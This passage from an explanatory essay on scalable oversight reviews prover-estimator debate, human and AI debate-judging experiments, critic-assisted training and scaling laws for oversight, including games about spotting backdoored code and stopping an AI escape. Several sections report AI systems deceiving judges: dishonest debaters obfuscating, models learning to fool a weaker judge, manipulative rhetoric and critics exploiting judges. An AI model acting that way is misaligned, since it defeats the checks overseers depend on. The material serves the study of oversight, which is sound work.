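*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims must be false, but can't tell which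 without factorising the number, which is practically impossible. It has to guess, and will probably choose a range with no factor, in which case the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

A long safety argument could likewise reach a wrong conclusion without anyone being able to identify the mistaken step. The problem arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

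Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. In their method, prover-estimator debate, one AI (the prover) divides its claim into subclaims. The other (the estimator) only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller subclaims until they reach one that a person can judge. In simplified form, the prover's reward at that point is:

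Reward = direction × (truth − estimate)

Direction is +1 if the prover labels the estimate too low and −1 if it labels it too high. Truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it picks a range and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. If the number were prime, all ten claims would be true and an honest prover would gain 0.1 every time. The prover therefore no longer benefits from lying, even though the estimator never finds the factor.

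But if the argument had 1,000 parts, the estimator could give each a 99.9% chance, and an honest prover would gain only 0.001. Tiny doubts about each part would add up to a serious doubt about a correct conclusion. The method therefore works best for what the researchers call stable arguments, which satisfy:

Chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance of error in any one part

The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any single part. If all 1,000 parts must be true, ρ is 1,000. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

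The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of layers of subclaims. With three layers, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The smaller the guaranteed reward, the more debates developers need to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones during training.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The question has a yes-or-no answer and divides into subclaims that end in questions people judge correctly.
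- An honest prover can answer every subclaim that might come up, and can find a stable argument for its answer.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which neither AI could do noticeably better by changing its strategy.
- Each step has only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computing costs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

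Under these assumptions, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, but there is no guarantee that any particular answer is correct. If an argument isn't stable, the method tends to reject it, which is safer than wrongly accepting it but could mean rejecting good research. The main theorem in an earlier preprint relied on a faulty definition of stability, which the researchers corrected in a version dated July 2026.

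### Do debates help people judge?

Experiments before 2025 gave mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so the debaters may have helped only by finding evidence. But a reviewer of AI research can often see all the evidence and needs help interpreting it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people, divided among five conditions. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. For comparison, others questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, a set-up called consultancy. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general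 topic.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, one judge | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant, but single judges were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for guessing. Single judges also started below chance, and some of their improvement could come from uncertain people guessing again. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy.

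An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar but smaller benefit. Debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

However, consultancy is a disputed baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real AI researcher would normally defend an answer it had chosen itself, so beating this kind of consultant is a fairly easy test.

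How a debater argues can also sway people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved 369 people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The study selected these debates because the rhetoric had swayed an AI judge.

### Do they help weaker AI judges?

People can't read every debate, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%.

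Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge whether a stronger model has correctly solved programming problems or logic puzzles. In the baseline, a fairer form of consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. The judge's score averaged how well it identified right answers and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers, and made no clear difference in the other two.

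In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people could easily start checking less too. A single critique was about as useful as a longer debate, so it may be enough for some tasks.

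Debate could also matter more during training than afterwards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version and also saw a critique in the other. The best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

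Those differences are small, but without the critic, the model increasingly learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept accuracy close to its peak, which is useful because developers working on problems without known answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

The researchers also had to restrain the critic, which won almost every debate in early trials by writing at great length, until they limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it for winning, so it learned to nitpick. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit their judges unless developers add such limits. A short critique might be enough to expose a wrong equation, but not to explain why an experiment on one model is weak evidence about another.

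### When the overseen system pulls ahead

Even if this help works now, the systems that people oversee may improve faster than the overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The formula is:

Chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

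Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers gave each model separate ratings for playing the overseer and the opponent in four games, and compared these with a rating of its general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily, then level off once further ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

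| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret opponent in a group | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Both improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, opponents hardly change | 9.4% |

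Debate looks much the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time.

The estimates allow for overseeing in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Adding stages makes each one more likely to succeed, but also adds another that could fail. For example, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Against a system 400 points ahead, a single stage would succeed 50% of the time. With two stages, each would have a 76% chance, and both would succeed 58% of the time. The overall chance would fall to 56% with three stages and 52% with four.

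These figures don't measure the odds of catching errors in alignment research. In the games, the researchers know who won, and they instructed the opponents to try to win. A reviewer of honest research has an easier task because no opponent is trying to fool her, but she may never find out whether she was right. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, but one generation could pass its blind spots to the next. The general ratings come from people's preferences between chatbot replies, which may have little to do with judging experiments.

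### Judgement and correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in the existing methods. One is that dividing a hard question can leave subquestions that are still hard. Most methods assume that a person can answer each subquestion correctly. In the coding experiment, an AI can help a reviewer compare two instruction files, but somebody must still judge whether the result would hold for a much more capable model. Division still helps if the subquestions are easier than the original, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

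The other gap is in combining the answers. Debate usually treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so if every step is right, the conclusion is too. A safety assessment combines uncertain findings that may all be wrong for the same reason, as in the earlier example of ten papers with a shared assumption. Prover-estimator debate partly handles this, because the estimator can treat subclaims as likely to fail together. But its theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, while a safety assessment has to produce a well-calibrated probability.

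Bowkis and colleagues propose, as one remedy, having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen to be as informative as possible. A second agent would see only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the condensed version would score. People would have much less to read and fewer connections between papers to work out. However, a condensed version could score well by reproducing a mistake in the original research, so a high score would not show that the conclusions are right.

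They also suggest testing oversight methods on problems that experts can answer but non-experts find hard. For example, biology students could use an AI critic to judge physics experiments, and physicists could grade their verdicts. Answers could also come from research completed after a model's training data ends. Researchers could also plant errors in a collection of papers and record which ones reviewers miss. Such tests would be much closer to alignment research than maths problems are. They still can't cover mistakes that the experts share, because the experts' answers are the standard.

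### Training on easier tasks

Developers might avoid some of this checking by training an AI on tasks that people can judge and relying on it to do equally well on harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design good new ones. The two tasks seem closely related, and a model that predicts these results well may have learned a lot about what makes models honest.

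But it may have learned only how models behave on those tests. If the tests confuse honesty with factual accuracy, the experiments it designs might do the same. To find out, people would have to recognise a good honesty experiment, which they couldn't do in the first place.

Some people expect that training models on a wider range of checkable tasks will also make them better at fuzzy ones, partly because models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can tell good writing from bad, so developers could train models on it fairly directly. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

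Researchers could study whether a model's skills carry over to problems that are harder to judge by training it on problems a student can judge and testing it on problems only a professor can. Weak-to-strong supervision is a related approach. A good result would be encouraging, but developers would still have to assume that it holds for problems no professor can judge. To justify that assumption, they would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge the hard tasks, which is the goal of scalable oversight.

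### When the checker is a copy of the researcher

The cheapest checker is often another copy of the model that did the research. A copy can still be useful because it can start without the researcher's earlier assumptions, read the records with one question in mind, and receive a reward for finding faults. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model learned to play both solver and critic, and the critic still helped the judge.

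But a copy may share the researcher's blind spots. If the model doesn't realise that a warning in the instructions can change a test's result, neither copy in a debate would mention the added line, and the human judge wouldn't hear the most important objection.

Panels of AI judges can benefit from variety. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a change small enough to be due to chance. When they used a mixture of models from different companies, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one, while the mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. The researchers also gave the mixed judges different personas, which may explain some of the improvement.

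Different models can make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best jury of three scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%. The strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

Before relying on a checker, developers could give it and the researcher the same set of flawed experiments and count the flaws that both miss. If the researcher misses 20 flaws and the checker catches 15 of those, the checker adds a lot, whether or not it is a copy of the researcher. If it catches only one, a different model or a human specialist would probably be a better use of the money. This test covers only known flaws, so developers would also need people who approach the research differently and might notice new kinds.
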